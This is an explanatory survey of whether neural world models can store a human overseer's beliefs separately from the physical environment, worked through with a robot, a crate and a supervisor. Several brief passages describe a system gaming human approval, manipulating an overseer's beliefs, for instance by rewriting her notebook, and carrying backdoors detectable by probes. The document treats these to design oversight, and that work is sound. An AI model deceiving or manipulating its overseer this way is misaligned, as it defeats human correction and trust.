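# Can Learned World Models Be Split into Environment and Human Components?

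## What would it mean to split a world model into a human part and an environment part?

A world model is the part of a learned system that predicts how its surroundings will change. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) begins its history of the term with him. Researchers still disagree about what the term covers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps a system understand, predict or decide. Such a model can leave out details that don't matter for its purpose, as a mathematical model of the atmosphere includes only what affects the forecast.

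A system's surroundings usually include people. A household robot or a coding assistant, for example, works among people who have beliefs and desires and react to what it does, so it must to some extent predict them to predict its surroundings well. It might store what it has learned about people separately from what it has learned about objects, or the two might be mixed throughout the system. This matters to designers because many systems learn from human approval, and an accurate model of what the judges believe and will approve can help a system do good work but also make bad work look good. If that model were stored separately, designers could inspect, correct or remove it. Some safety researchers would prefer systems with no model of people at all.

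### Latent state

The state of an environment is its actual condition. An observation is whatever part of that state reaches the sensors, and it is usually incomplete. A camera, for example, shows the front of a shelf but not what is behind the boxes. To predict well from incomplete observations, a system has to combine what it has seen and done so far into an internal summary, called its latent state. In a neural network, the latent state is a list of unlabeled numbers, often thousands of them.

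Some systems have a separate network for prediction. In others, such as large language models, nobody builds a world model on purpose. Text is full of events, actions and their consequences, as Zhu points out, so a network that learns to predict the next word may also learn a model of the world.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that any agent that reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a bounded rate of failure, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a method for extracting the model. One gives the agent many either-or goals and uses its choices to estimate how likely each change in the environment is. The estimates are more accurate when the agent fails less often and can handle longer chains of sub-goals. The method recovers nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate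 outcomes. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from the latter is less accurate. Neither result covers how the model is laid out inside the agent, so an agent can contain a full model of its surroundings in which every number mixes information about people and crates.

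### A crate, two shelves and a supervisor

For example, a robot's job might be to put a crate on shelf B in a storeroom with two shelves, A and B. A supervisor in the next room watches through a camera, forms a belief about which shelf the crate is on, and presses an approve or reject button. Approval gives the robot its reward and starts a conveyor that carries off whatever is on shelf B. The supervisor is the robot's overseer, the person or process whose judgement of the work determines the system's reward or its permission to act.

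The crate's location and her belief about its location are separate facts. They usually agree, but when the picture is blurred or she looked too early, they don't, and she presses the button based on what she believes.

The environment component of the robot's world model, s, represents physical things (the crate, the shelves, the robot's arm, the camera and where it points) and how they change. The human component, z, represents the supervisor's beliefs, goals, standards and likely actions. Her standards are an example of delicate state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A factored representation stores s and z in separate sets of dimensions. The alternative is a joint code, which might use one arbitrary symbol for "crate on A, she believes B" and another for "crate on B, she believes B", with no part of any symbol representing the crate's location alone.

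Robotics researchers make much the same distinction using different terms. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposes a physical world model alongside a "mental world model" of the user's goals, intentions and emotions. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that a purely physical model covers how actions move objects, but not how people act on what they observe.

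### The split as a formula

Let a be the robot's action, o what the supervisor sees and u what she does, and let a prime mark a value one step later. The split then amounts to a claim about how the next step depends on the present one:

P(o, z′, u, s′ | s, z, a) = P(o | s) · P(z′ | z, o) · P(u | z′) · P(s′ | s, a, u)

P(o | s) is the chance that she sees a given picture, which depends only on the state of the storeroom. P(z′ | z, o) describes how her thinking changes, given what she thought before and what she has just seen. P(u | z′) is her choice of button given what she now thinks. P(s′ | s, a, u) is the physics, including the conveyor that her button may have started.

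An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose the crate is still on A but she believes it is on B. The camera shows it on A 90% of the time and makes it look like it is on B the other 10%. When the picture contradicts her belief, she changes her mind 80% of the time. She approves 95% of the time if she believes the crate is on B, and 5% of the time if she believes it is on A. After looking, she still believes B with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the chance of approval is 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.05, or about 30%. If the robot had turned the camera to the wall a step earlier, only P(o | s) would be different in the calculation, but she would have seen nothing new and kept her belief, and the chance of approval would be 95% with the crate still on the wrong shelf.

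The split restricts the model by leaving variables out of each factor. The factor for her mind omits the robot's action, so the robot can affect her beliefs only by changing something that she then sees. The physics omits her mind, so her beliefs cannot move a crate directly. Her mind and the physical world therefore affect each other only through o and u. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) calls social dynamics reflexive because people's beliefs about the state change the state; here they can do so only through the button. The restrictions also make the model much smaller. If each of the seven quantities takes two values, an unrestricted model needs 120 probabilities and the factored one needs 16.

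The interactive POMDP, a planning framework for an agent that shares its environment with others, is a close precursor of the formula. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematics for acting on incomplete observations.) *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) defines each state as a pair, the physical state and a model of the other agent. The framework assumes that no agent's action changes another agent's model directly, which rules out "mind control"; beliefs change only after an observation. Anything that affects another agent's senses is part of the physical state, just as the camera's direction is part of s. The order of events differs a little from the formula's, because the other agent acts on its old belief and then observes.

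The same work illustrates the problem with having no z at all, using a game in which a player must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them, and may first listen for growls. If the player's model treats a second player as noise that occasionally opens a door, an earlier growl becomes less informative, because the noise may have changed things since. The player also cannot improve its model of the second player, however long the game goes on. Similarly, a robot whose model treats the supervisor's button as a coin with a fixed bias cannot learn that she is stricter on Mondays, however much experience it gets.

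### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A trained network need not have the internal structure that the formula describes. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about video generators. In theory, these consist of an internal state, a rule for updating it and a renderer that draws the picture, but in practice the state stays implicit and the generator is a single mapping from input to frames.

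"The network has a separate human component" can mean three things. It can mean that an engineer can use the network's activity to decode the supervisor's belief separately from the crate's position. It can mean that different parts of the network compute the two. Or it can mean that the engineer can change one without changing the rules for the other.

The crate example shows how decoding can succeed even when independent change fails. Suppose we can decode two numbers from the network, one for the crate's location and one for her belief about it, each 0 for shelf A and 1 for shelf B. She was right nearly every time during training, so the two numbers nearly always matched. The network learned to predict whether the gripper will find the crate on shelf B by giving the crate number a weight of 0.7 and the belief number a weight of 0.3. This rule makes no errors while the numbers match. But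 if we change only the belief number from 0 to 1, with the crate still on A, the predicted chance of finding the crate on B rises from 0 to 30%, even though her belief doesn't affect where the crate is.

### Probes, ablation and interchange interventions

Researchers test for decoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. They would run the robot's network on thousands of scenes, record the activity at one layer, and label each scene with the supervisor's belief. They would then fit the classifier on some of the scenes and score it on the rest. The scenes must include many in which she is wrong, because otherwise the probe may be detecting the actual state of the crate instead of her belief about it.

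High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. The robot's network might encode her belief early on and then predict her verdict from the crate's true position. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed that this kind of mismatch is possible by constructing a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself, so careful researchers fit the same probe to random labels and report the difference between the two scores. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm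 by intervening on the network.

Ablation tests whether different parts of a network compute the human and environment predictions. Researchers remove or overwrite chosen internal units and see which predictions get worse. If the robot's network handles the two separately, wiping one set of units should ruin its predictions of the verdict but not its predictions about the gripper, and wiping another set should do the reverse. Barez and colleagues advise comparing the results with those from wiping an equal number of random units, since removing almost any large enough set does some damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that the outcome also depends on what replaces the units' activity (zeros, an average, or activity from another input) and on how the damage is measured. If wiping the units does no damage, they may still have been involved,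 because the network may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

Researchers can test for independent change with an interchange intervention, in which they copy a piece of internal activity from one run of a network into another to see what that piece controls. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The network is given 1, 2 and 3, but the piece thought to hold the sum of the first two is replaced with the same piece from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If that piece does hold the sum, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In the storeroom, researchers would start with a scene in which the crate is on A and the supervisor knows it, then copy in the supposed belief from a scene in which the crate is on B and she knows that. The predicted verdict should change from reject to approve, while the predicted position of the crate should stay at A until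 her button has had time to affect it.

Ablation and interchange can give different results. Suppose the network stores the sum of the crate number and the belief number in one unit and the crate number minus the belief number in another. Ablating either unit damages both predictions, so ablation reveals no separate parts. Yet raising the first unit and lowering the second by the same amount changes the belief number but not the crate number. Swaps can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a swap changed behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the information.

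### Separation by degrees

In real networks, separation is usually a matter of degree. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran interchange interventions on facts about cities in Llama2-7B, a small, older language model. They copied part of the activity for Tokyo into a prompt about Paris and checked whether the model placed Paris in Asia while still answering that Parisians speak French. One score measured how often the target fact changed, and another measured how often the other facts stayed the same. The average of the two scores, out of a perfect 100, was about 40 when the researchers swapped the entire activity vector. Their best method, which learned a small subspace to swap, reached 60 on unfamiliar cities and other entities and 66 on unfamiliar phrasings. Swapping a larger part generally changed the target fact more reliably but also disturbed the other facts more.

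Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but none of the five supervised methods they tried could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. That consistency suggests that the entanglement comes from the model rather than the methods. Better methods still help, though. On the newer Gemma-2 2B, *MIB* (2025) found that swapping the full vector failed to isolate a city's country, while swapping a learned subspace isolated it with high accuracy in the middle layers.

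Barez and colleagues propose graded scores for such cases. Necessity is the share of an ability that disappears when researchers ablate a component, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they replace everything else. Specificity is the share of an intervention's total effect that is on its target. If copying in the supervisor's belief shifts the predicted verdict by 0.8 and the predicted position of the crate by 0.2, specificity is 0.8.

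How much separation a designer needs depends on the purpose. An alarm may need only decoding. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected a language model's hidden backdoor behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, without any account of the mechanism behind it. Correcting a system's mistaken view of its supervisor requires more separation, because changing z must not disturb the predictions about crates. Removing z altogether is harder still, because every physical rule that depends on her belief, like the one with the 0.3 weight, will then give wrong predictions.

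## Where does a person end and the environment begin?

People are physical objects. The supervisor's belief that the crate is on shelf B is some arrangement of neurons, and a detailed enough simulation of the building and everyone in it would predict her button presses without a separate human component. So it isn't obvious that there is a boundary between s and z for a network to discover. The boundary might exist only because designers find it useful.

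Nobody has such a simulation. A robot observes only some of a person's inputs and outputs, and has to base its predictions on those. Whether the person forms a separate part of the problem depends on which predictions the robot needs to make.

### Three channels

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an interface, a choice of signals that pass between an agent and its surroundings. The agent receives observations and produces actions. Given an interface, one can model three different things. The environment channel gives the probability of observations given actions. The agent channel gives the probability of actions given observations. The joint process gives the probability of both streams together when the agent and environment are connected.

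Suppose we treat the supervisor as the agent, with camera pictures as her observations and button presses as her actions. A model of the agent channel predicts what she would press after any sequence of pictures, including sequences she will never see. A model of the environment channel predicts which pictures would follow any sequence of presses, including presses she would never make. A model of the joint process predicts the pictures and presses on an ordinary day in the storeroom. The agent and environment channels roughly match the two halves of the earlier formula, since the agent channel consists of her thinking and her choice of button, and the environment channel consists of the physics and the camera.

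The three models can differ greatly in size. Two histories count as the same state of a model if they lead to the same predictions, so the smallest accurate model has one state for each distinct set of predictions. Baltieri and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden bit. The agent can either "reset" the bit, which replaces it with a fair coin flip, or "hold" it, which leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

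If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, then after a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 90%. If the agent holds and reads another 1, the probability rises to 98.8%, and after a third it is 99.9%. Each probability gives a different chance that the next hold will also give a 1 (82%, 89.0% and 89.9%). The environment doesn't limit how many times an agent can hold, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

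The agent in the example is much simpler. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and otherwise it resets immediately. Three states are enough to predict its actions from any readings. Because the agent never holds more than twice in a row, connecting it to the environment rules out longer runs of holds. The joint model therefore has only five states, even though the environment's own model has infinitely many: the agent is about to reset, or about to hold for the first time with the chance of a 1 at 90% or 10%, or about to hold for the second time with the chance at 98.8% or 50%.

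### What recordings leave out

The joint model is small because it omits actions that the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues prove that it determines the environment model only for actions that the agent actually takes. In the example, this restricted environment model has five ordinary states and a sixth that stands for everything left undetermined, such as what would happen after a third hold. By the same result, the joint model determines the agent's behaviour only for observations that actually occur. Because the readings in the example are noisy, every sequence of readings can occur, so the joint model fully determines the agent's behaviour.

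Recordings of a person at work are samples from the joint process of the person and her environment. We can learn more about her from them when her observations are more varied, and more about her environment when her actions are more varied.

Two storerooms can work differently and still produce identical recordings. Suppose both have perfect cameras and a supervisor who never makes a mistake. In the first, her approve button starts the conveyor. In the second, the button is connected to nothing, and a weight sensor under shelf B starts the conveyor at the moment she presses it. Both sets of recordings show the crate reaching shelf B, the supervisor approving, and the conveyor running. But if she approved with the crate still on shelf A, the conveyor would run only in the first room. A network trained only on the original recordings has no evidence of whether the button or the sensor starts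 the conveyor, and no amount of further footage of the same behaviour would help. Footage of a few mistakes by the supervisor would show which one does.

Much of the text and video used for training records people acting, so a network that predicts it well may have learned how people and their environment behave together without learning what would happen if people acted otherwise. Baltieri and colleagues raise this possibility for compact representations learned from an agent's own runs. However, they prove their theorems for ideal minimal models and leave trained networks to future work. A real network is also trained on many people in similar situations, so one person's unusual choice can supply an example that another's routine leaves out.

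### Can the data show where to cut?

In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) ask when a large world model can be split into smaller ones without losing accuracy. They represent a world model as a transducer, which turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs and carries some memory from step to step. A group of variables counts as a module driven by the rest if, once its present memory and future inputs are known, its past doesn't help predict its future. They measure how much information the past still adds, and the split is exact if it adds none. Their algorithm removes the smallest module that passes this test, then repeats on what is left.

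One example is a solar-powered Mars rover. Its motor commands affect the camera's pictures only by changing the rover's position, so navigation can be separated first as a module. The weather also forms its own module, because nothing the rover does affects it. The battery and the rover's internal temperature, however, cannot be separated. The battery's efficiency depends on the temperature, and the heater works only if the battery has power, so knowing either one improves predictions of the other.

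The supervisor and the storeroom have the same problem, because the pictures affect her button presses and her presses affect later pictures through the conveyor. The test would find a single block if applied only to the recorded streams. It couldn't treat either stream as a module driven by the other, since her past presses carry information about future pictures and past pictures carry information about her future presses.

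That does not mean that the two are inseparable, because Boyd and colleagues' decomposition results cover only networks without feedback. In an appendix, they show that a feedback loop has a simple factorisation of its own:

P(actions, observations) = E(observations | actions) · A(actions | observations)

E describes how the environment responds to any actions, and A describes how the agent responds to any observations. The product of E and A is exact, but writing it down requires already knowing which signals are the actions and which are the observations. Even without feedback, the algorithm can return different splits of the same data when several modules tie for smallest. The paper includes no experiments on trained networks.

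### Rewiring the conveyor

One can look for the boundary by changing the world and seeing what adapts, instead of searching recordings for it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse chooses between two squares, one of which contains cheese, but slips on ice and ends up in the wrong square a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If the experimenters then usually put the cheese on the left, and let the mouse learn this from repeated trials, it starts going left.

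Adapting alone doesn't show that the mouse has a goal, because many things change together for reasons unrelated to goals. So in the second part of the test, the experimenters stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect what the mouse chooses.

The supervisor passes the test. Suppose she wants crates on shelf B to leave on the conveyor. If we rewire the buttons so that "reject" starts the conveyor, and tell her, she will begin pressing "reject" when she sees a crate on B. If we instead disconnect both buttons and tell her, changes to the conveyor will stop affecting what she presses. She has to know about the rewiring or disconnection to adapt to it.

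A crate that falls off its shelf and happens to land on a conveyor's off switch doesn't count as an agent, because it would have fallen the same way if the switch had been rewired to do the opposite. Kenton and colleagues make this point with a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the policy doesn't once it is frozen. The storeroom robot might therefore fail the test even though its supervisor passes.

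This definition conflicts with a common assumption in causal machine learning, that a system's mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others. The assumption works well for physical laws. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. But an agent's decision rule changes in response to other mechanisms, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on independence are limited to data produced without agents.

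The formula for the split seems to make the same mistake, since it uses a fixed rule, P(u | z′), for which button the supervisor presses. But the formula still works if z includes her beliefs about how the conveyor works as well as where the crate is. When she learns of the rewiring, that observation changes z and the rule stays the same. A human component that stored only her belief about the crate would mispredict which button she presses after the rewiring.

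Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would also fail to separate a human overseer from a robot that fully shared her goals. The algorithm groups decisions into agents according to the goal they serve. The researchers consider an assistance game, in which a robot learns a person's preferences by watching her and tries to satisfy them. Since the robot and the person have the same goal, the algorithm assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. They hope to fix this with a better grouping rule.

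### Drawing the boundary by hand

Interactive POMDPs avoid the search altogether, because the designer declares in advance which part of the world is another agent. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, the model of that agent can itself contain a model of the first agent, and so on forever, so the designer chooses a depth and builds up to it:

IS₀ = S

ISₖ = S × Mₖ₋₁

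S is the set of physical states, and ISₖ is the set of states that a level-k agent considers. Mₖ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the other agent. Each model includes that agent's abilities, preferences, and beliefs about the states one level down. At level 1, the robot tracks where the crate is and where the supervisor believes it is. At level 2, it also tracks what she believes about the robot's belief, which would matter if she were trying to tell whether the robot had misplaced the crate by accident.

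The state space grows quickly with depth. Suppose the supervisor's preferences are known and we round every probability to the nearest tenth. Her belief about the crate then takes one of 11 values. Since the crate has two possible positions, the robot has 2 × 11 = 22 states to consider at level 1. At level 2, her belief is a distribution over 22 possibilities (two crate positions times 11 beliefs the robot might have). There are about 44 million such distributions, and so about 89 million states.

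Without rounding, the number of states is infinite. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls exact solutions "prohibitively expensive" and lists two other problems. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks, and nested reasoning makes both the number of states and the number of plans harder to manage. Adding people also increases the number of states, even with rounding. At level 1, five supervisors with separate beliefs would give 2 × 11⁵ states, or about 322,000. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, try to limit this growth by using anonymity, which holds when it matters how many agents take an action but not which ones.

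*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) instead keeps a limited sample of possible beliefs at each level and updates only those. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs but does not reduce the number of possible plans. Other researchers train a network to supply the model of the other agent. In both cases, the designer separates the other agent from the environment, so the success of these systems is not evidence that a network would find that separation unaided.

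### Why the theorem about general agents doesn't help

The proof by Richens and colleagues that capable agents must contain world models bears on part of the question. If the theorem's assumptions hold and the supervisor affects what happens in the storeroom, a robot that can reach a wide range of goals there must have learned to predict her.

For each state, action and possible next state, the theorem limits the error in the recovered probability to

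√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For example, if a transition has a true probability of 30%, and the robot handles sequences of 101 sub-goals with a failure rate of at most 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points.

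But the states in this calculation are states of the whole world, like the symbols of a joint code. The proof would still hold if we replaced every state with an arbitrary serial number. People are part of the environment that the calculation recovers. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or alert an engineer, and having found the engineer is just another state for the robot to reach.

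Some of the assumptions are also awkward when the environment contains people. The rules of the environment must not change over time, so anything the supervisor learns has to count as a change of state. Every state must be reachable from every other. This assumption fails if the supervisor catches the robot cheating and never trusts it again.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can tell that it has reached them. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. By the same reasoning, success at goals about pictures and button presses would not prove that a robot had modelled the supervisor's beliefs. The test would need goals about those beliefs,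 such as getting her to believe that the crate is on B.

### The supervisor's notebook

Someone could object that all of this assumes a clear boundary around the person. Suppose the supervisor has a poor memory and writes down in a notebook where she last saw each crate. If she has written B for a crate, she acts as if she believes it is at B. The notebook functions as her memory, but it is also a physical object on a desk. Habits and bodies cause similar problems. She may press "approve" at the end of a shift without thinking, or a sedative in her coffee may change her judgement without giving her any information.

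A split is always relative to an interface. If we put the interface at a woman's eyes and hands, her notebook belongs to the environment, because she observes it when she reads and acts on it when she writes. If we put it at the camera feed and the buttons, the notebook is on her side, and the agent channel describes the woman and her notebook together. We can predict the same button presses with either choice.

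Kenton and colleagues reach a similar view of agency. In their framework, whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a person's decision but includes its immediate effect, the effect counts as the decision instead. The number of agents can also depend on the model's level of detail. In one of their examples, a learning system has one part that chooses actions and another that rates them. These parts are two agents with different goals in a detailed model, but a single agent in a coarser one.

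This doesn't make the answers arbitrary. Once we fix the interface, the size of the smallest accurate model is a mathematical fact, and we can test whether the supervisor adapts to a rewired conveyor. We can test her end-of-shift habit the same way. If she keeps pressing "approve" after we tell her about the rewiring, her pressing is like the thermostat's switching, at least until she notices and breaks the habit.

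Some interfaces are also better than others for a given purpose. The formula for the split assumes that the robot can affect the supervisor's mind only through what she observes. That assumption is false if the notebook is part of z and the robot can reach the desk, because the robot can then rewrite part of z directly. Moving the notebook into s fixes this. Handling the sedative requires widening o to include everything that enters her body, not just what she sees. A designer worried about manipulation should therefore put everything the robot can touch on the environment's side. Training a network only to predict the next camera frame does not favor this boundary, and the network might group the notebook with the supervisor because each is so useful for predicting the other.

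## Can a network find the split from prediction alone?

Suppose a designer has chosen a boundary between the supervisor's mind and everything the robot can touch. The robot's network gets no information about this boundary. It receives camera frames and button presses, and is trained only to predict the next ones. It might still store s and z separately, either because the data rule out every other arrangement or because training happens to favour this one. Statisticians have studied the first possibility for decades. The experiments on the second are recent and use very small networks.

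### Two variables that no data can separate

A model is identifiable if different settings of its hidden quantities always produce different data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the curve's mean divided by its standard deviation, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

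A split between people and things can fail in the same way. Let s be how far the crate sits from the middle of its shelf, and let z be how strict the supervisor is that day, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and neither carries any information about the other. Now define two new variables:

p = (z + s)/√2

q = (z − s)/√2

Both p and q also have mean 0 and variance 1. They are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables like these means they are independent. On a scatter plot, the pairs (s, z) form a round cloud, and switching to p and q rotates it by 45 degrees, so it looks the same.

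A network could store p and q, much like the sum and difference in the earlier ablation example, and predict just as well as one that stores s and z. But if an engineer raises p by 1 to make the predicted supervisor stricter, this also moves the predicted crate by 0.71 units.

The ambiguity disappears if the variables are not Gaussian and the observations are simple weighted sums of them. If s and z are uniformly distributed, for example, the cloud is a square, and the directions of its sides show which variables are the original ones. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this by looking for the least Gaussian combinations, since a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

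### Nonlinear mixtures

A camera image depends nonlinearly on a crate's position and a person's mood, and ICA's method fails for general nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999, extending a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

The construction works for any two measurements, such as people's heights and weights. We can replace each person's weight with their weight rank among people of the same height. The ranks are spread evenly at every height, so rank is independent of height, and the two together still determine weight. But we could also start with body mass index and rank people's heights among those with the same index. This gives a different pair of independent variables that describes the same people just as completely. There are infinitely many such pairs, and we can't use independence to choose among them because they all have it.

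Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They concluded that a model cannot learn to separate hidden factors without labels unless both the model and the data come with helpful built-in assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains the argument. Suppose a method perfectly separates the factors that generated some data. A second set of factors, made by thoroughly mixing the first, could always have generated exactly the same data. The method would give the same answer for both sets, so for one of them its answer would mix the factors together. The proof covers independent factors with any distribution, not just Gaussian ones.

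Separation may still happen in practice, even though the data can't guarantee it. But when Locatello and colleagues trained many models, they found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated ones without labels. Better separation also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

### Information that would settle it

The impossibility proofs assume that each observation is an independent draw, but in video and text each moment depends on earlier ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 2017 theorem under which hidden variables become identifiable, up to a rescaling of each, if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The variables must also be independent of each other at every time lag, which rules out many of the alternatives that a single snapshot allows. In the storeroom, the supervisor's strictness might meet this condition,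 but her belief about the crate would not, because it depends mainly on where the crate was when she last looked.

Labels can also help. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives class, domain and time as examples of such "auxiliary variables". The label doesn't have to reveal the hidden variables. Results by Khemakhem and others, which underlie a method called iVAE, instead require the hidden variables to be independent within each labelled group and their distributions to change from group to group in enough different ways. Suppose the label is the day of the week. The crates might be scattered more widely than usual on Tuesdays, and the supervisor's strictness might vary more on Mondays. Comparing these days with an ordinary day could separate the two variables. If instead both varied more on busy days, in the same proportion, and all other days were alike, the label would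 not be enough.

Causal representation learning, the attempt to recover hidden causes from raw observations, can handle variables that influence each other. It usually requires interventions, events that change some of the variables from outside. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews many versions of this requirement. Some theorems require interventions that completely override a variable's normal causes, while others allow "soft" interventions that only alter how those causes act. Some also require a record of which variables each intervention targeted.

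CITRIS, a method for learning from video, uses such a record, but its successor BISCUIT doesn't. As *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains, BISCUIT assumes that at each step an agent either interacts with a hidden variable or doesn't, and it has to infer which. To work without the record, it needs each variable to have its own pattern of interactions, so no two variables can always be affected together.

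In the storeroom, some events must change either the crate's location or the supervisor's belief about it, but not both. A colleague might phone her and wrongly say that the crate is on shelf B, or someone might move the crate while the camera is off. CITRIS would also need a log of which of these events happened and when. BISCUIT would not need the log, but it would still need the events. If every move happened in view of the camera, and each time step lasted long enough for her to notice, her belief and the crate's location would always change together.

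The number of such events can be small. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that the number of interventions can grow with only the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. Each intervention can affect several variables, and nobody has to choose or know its targets in advance. This is plausible on a rough count, since ten events, each of which either affects a variable or doesn't, allow 1,024 different patterns. But careful staff who keep the camera on and never mislead each other may not produce even the few events needed.

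### Recent guarantees for predictive models

Two results from 2026 come closer to the way engineers now train world models. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a network that turns each observation into a short code. Training makes the codes of successive observations similar while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. If the world's hidden variables are independent Gaussians that drift randomly over time, the best possible code is the true variables up to a rotation.

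The proof shows that the training penalises nonlinear distortion because it makes successive codes less alike. If a variable's value at one step has a correlation of 0.9 with its value at the next, the quadratic part of a distorted code has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and the cubic part 0.73. A rotation isn't penalised, so the p and q problem arises again. Better planning wouldn't necessarily reveal the rotation either. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, when the planning objective doesn't change under rotation, the rotated code gives the same plans as the true variables.

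Their theorem covers passive observation. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that the theorem does not establish how the dynamics depend on actions, which the robot needs to know before it turns a camera or moves a crate.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation without using labels. Its example is a robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one hidden variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup may also move the knife. The method selects the rotation with the fewest links between hidden variables and the parts of the observation they affect. Suppose the crate affects 100 pixels and the supervisor's state affects 50 others. Storing them in separate variables gives 150 links. If both variables mix the two, each affects all 150 pixels, for a total of 300 links.

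The guarantee requires each hidden variable to affect a different set of observations, though the sets may overlap. (It also assumes that certain exact cancellations don't occur.) A crate and a person would usually meet this requirement. A person's beliefs and goals might not, because both show up only in what she does. If she walks to shelf A, she may think the crate is there, or she may want something else from that shelf. The same pixels change either way. The method might therefore separate the person from the crate without separating her beliefs from her goals. It also starts from the rotated code in Klindt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the variables are independent, and her belief about the crate violates that assumption because it depends on the crate.

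Designers could instead label only the physical side. According to a theorem in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), if training ties one block of a model's code to known physical quantities, that block recovers them up to shifting, scaling and linear mixing, given some conditions on the data. This would suit a storeroom, where crate positions are far easier to measure than beliefs. But for the rest of the code, the theorem guarantees only that the code as a whole loses no information, so the remaining block could still mix the crate's position with the supervisor's belief.

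### Five hidden processes in one stream

The impossibility theorems concern what data can guarantee for every possible learner. A particular kind of network may still tend to learn one solution among many that fit equally well. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers, the networks behind most language models, tend to learn solutions made of separate parts.

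The researchers generated data from five small random processes that run side by side. Three of them have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step. The other two have three-dimensional hidden states and emit one of four symbols. They then gave every combination of five symbols its own number. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. The transformer received only these numbers, with no sign that each stood for five symbols, and was trained only to predict the next token.

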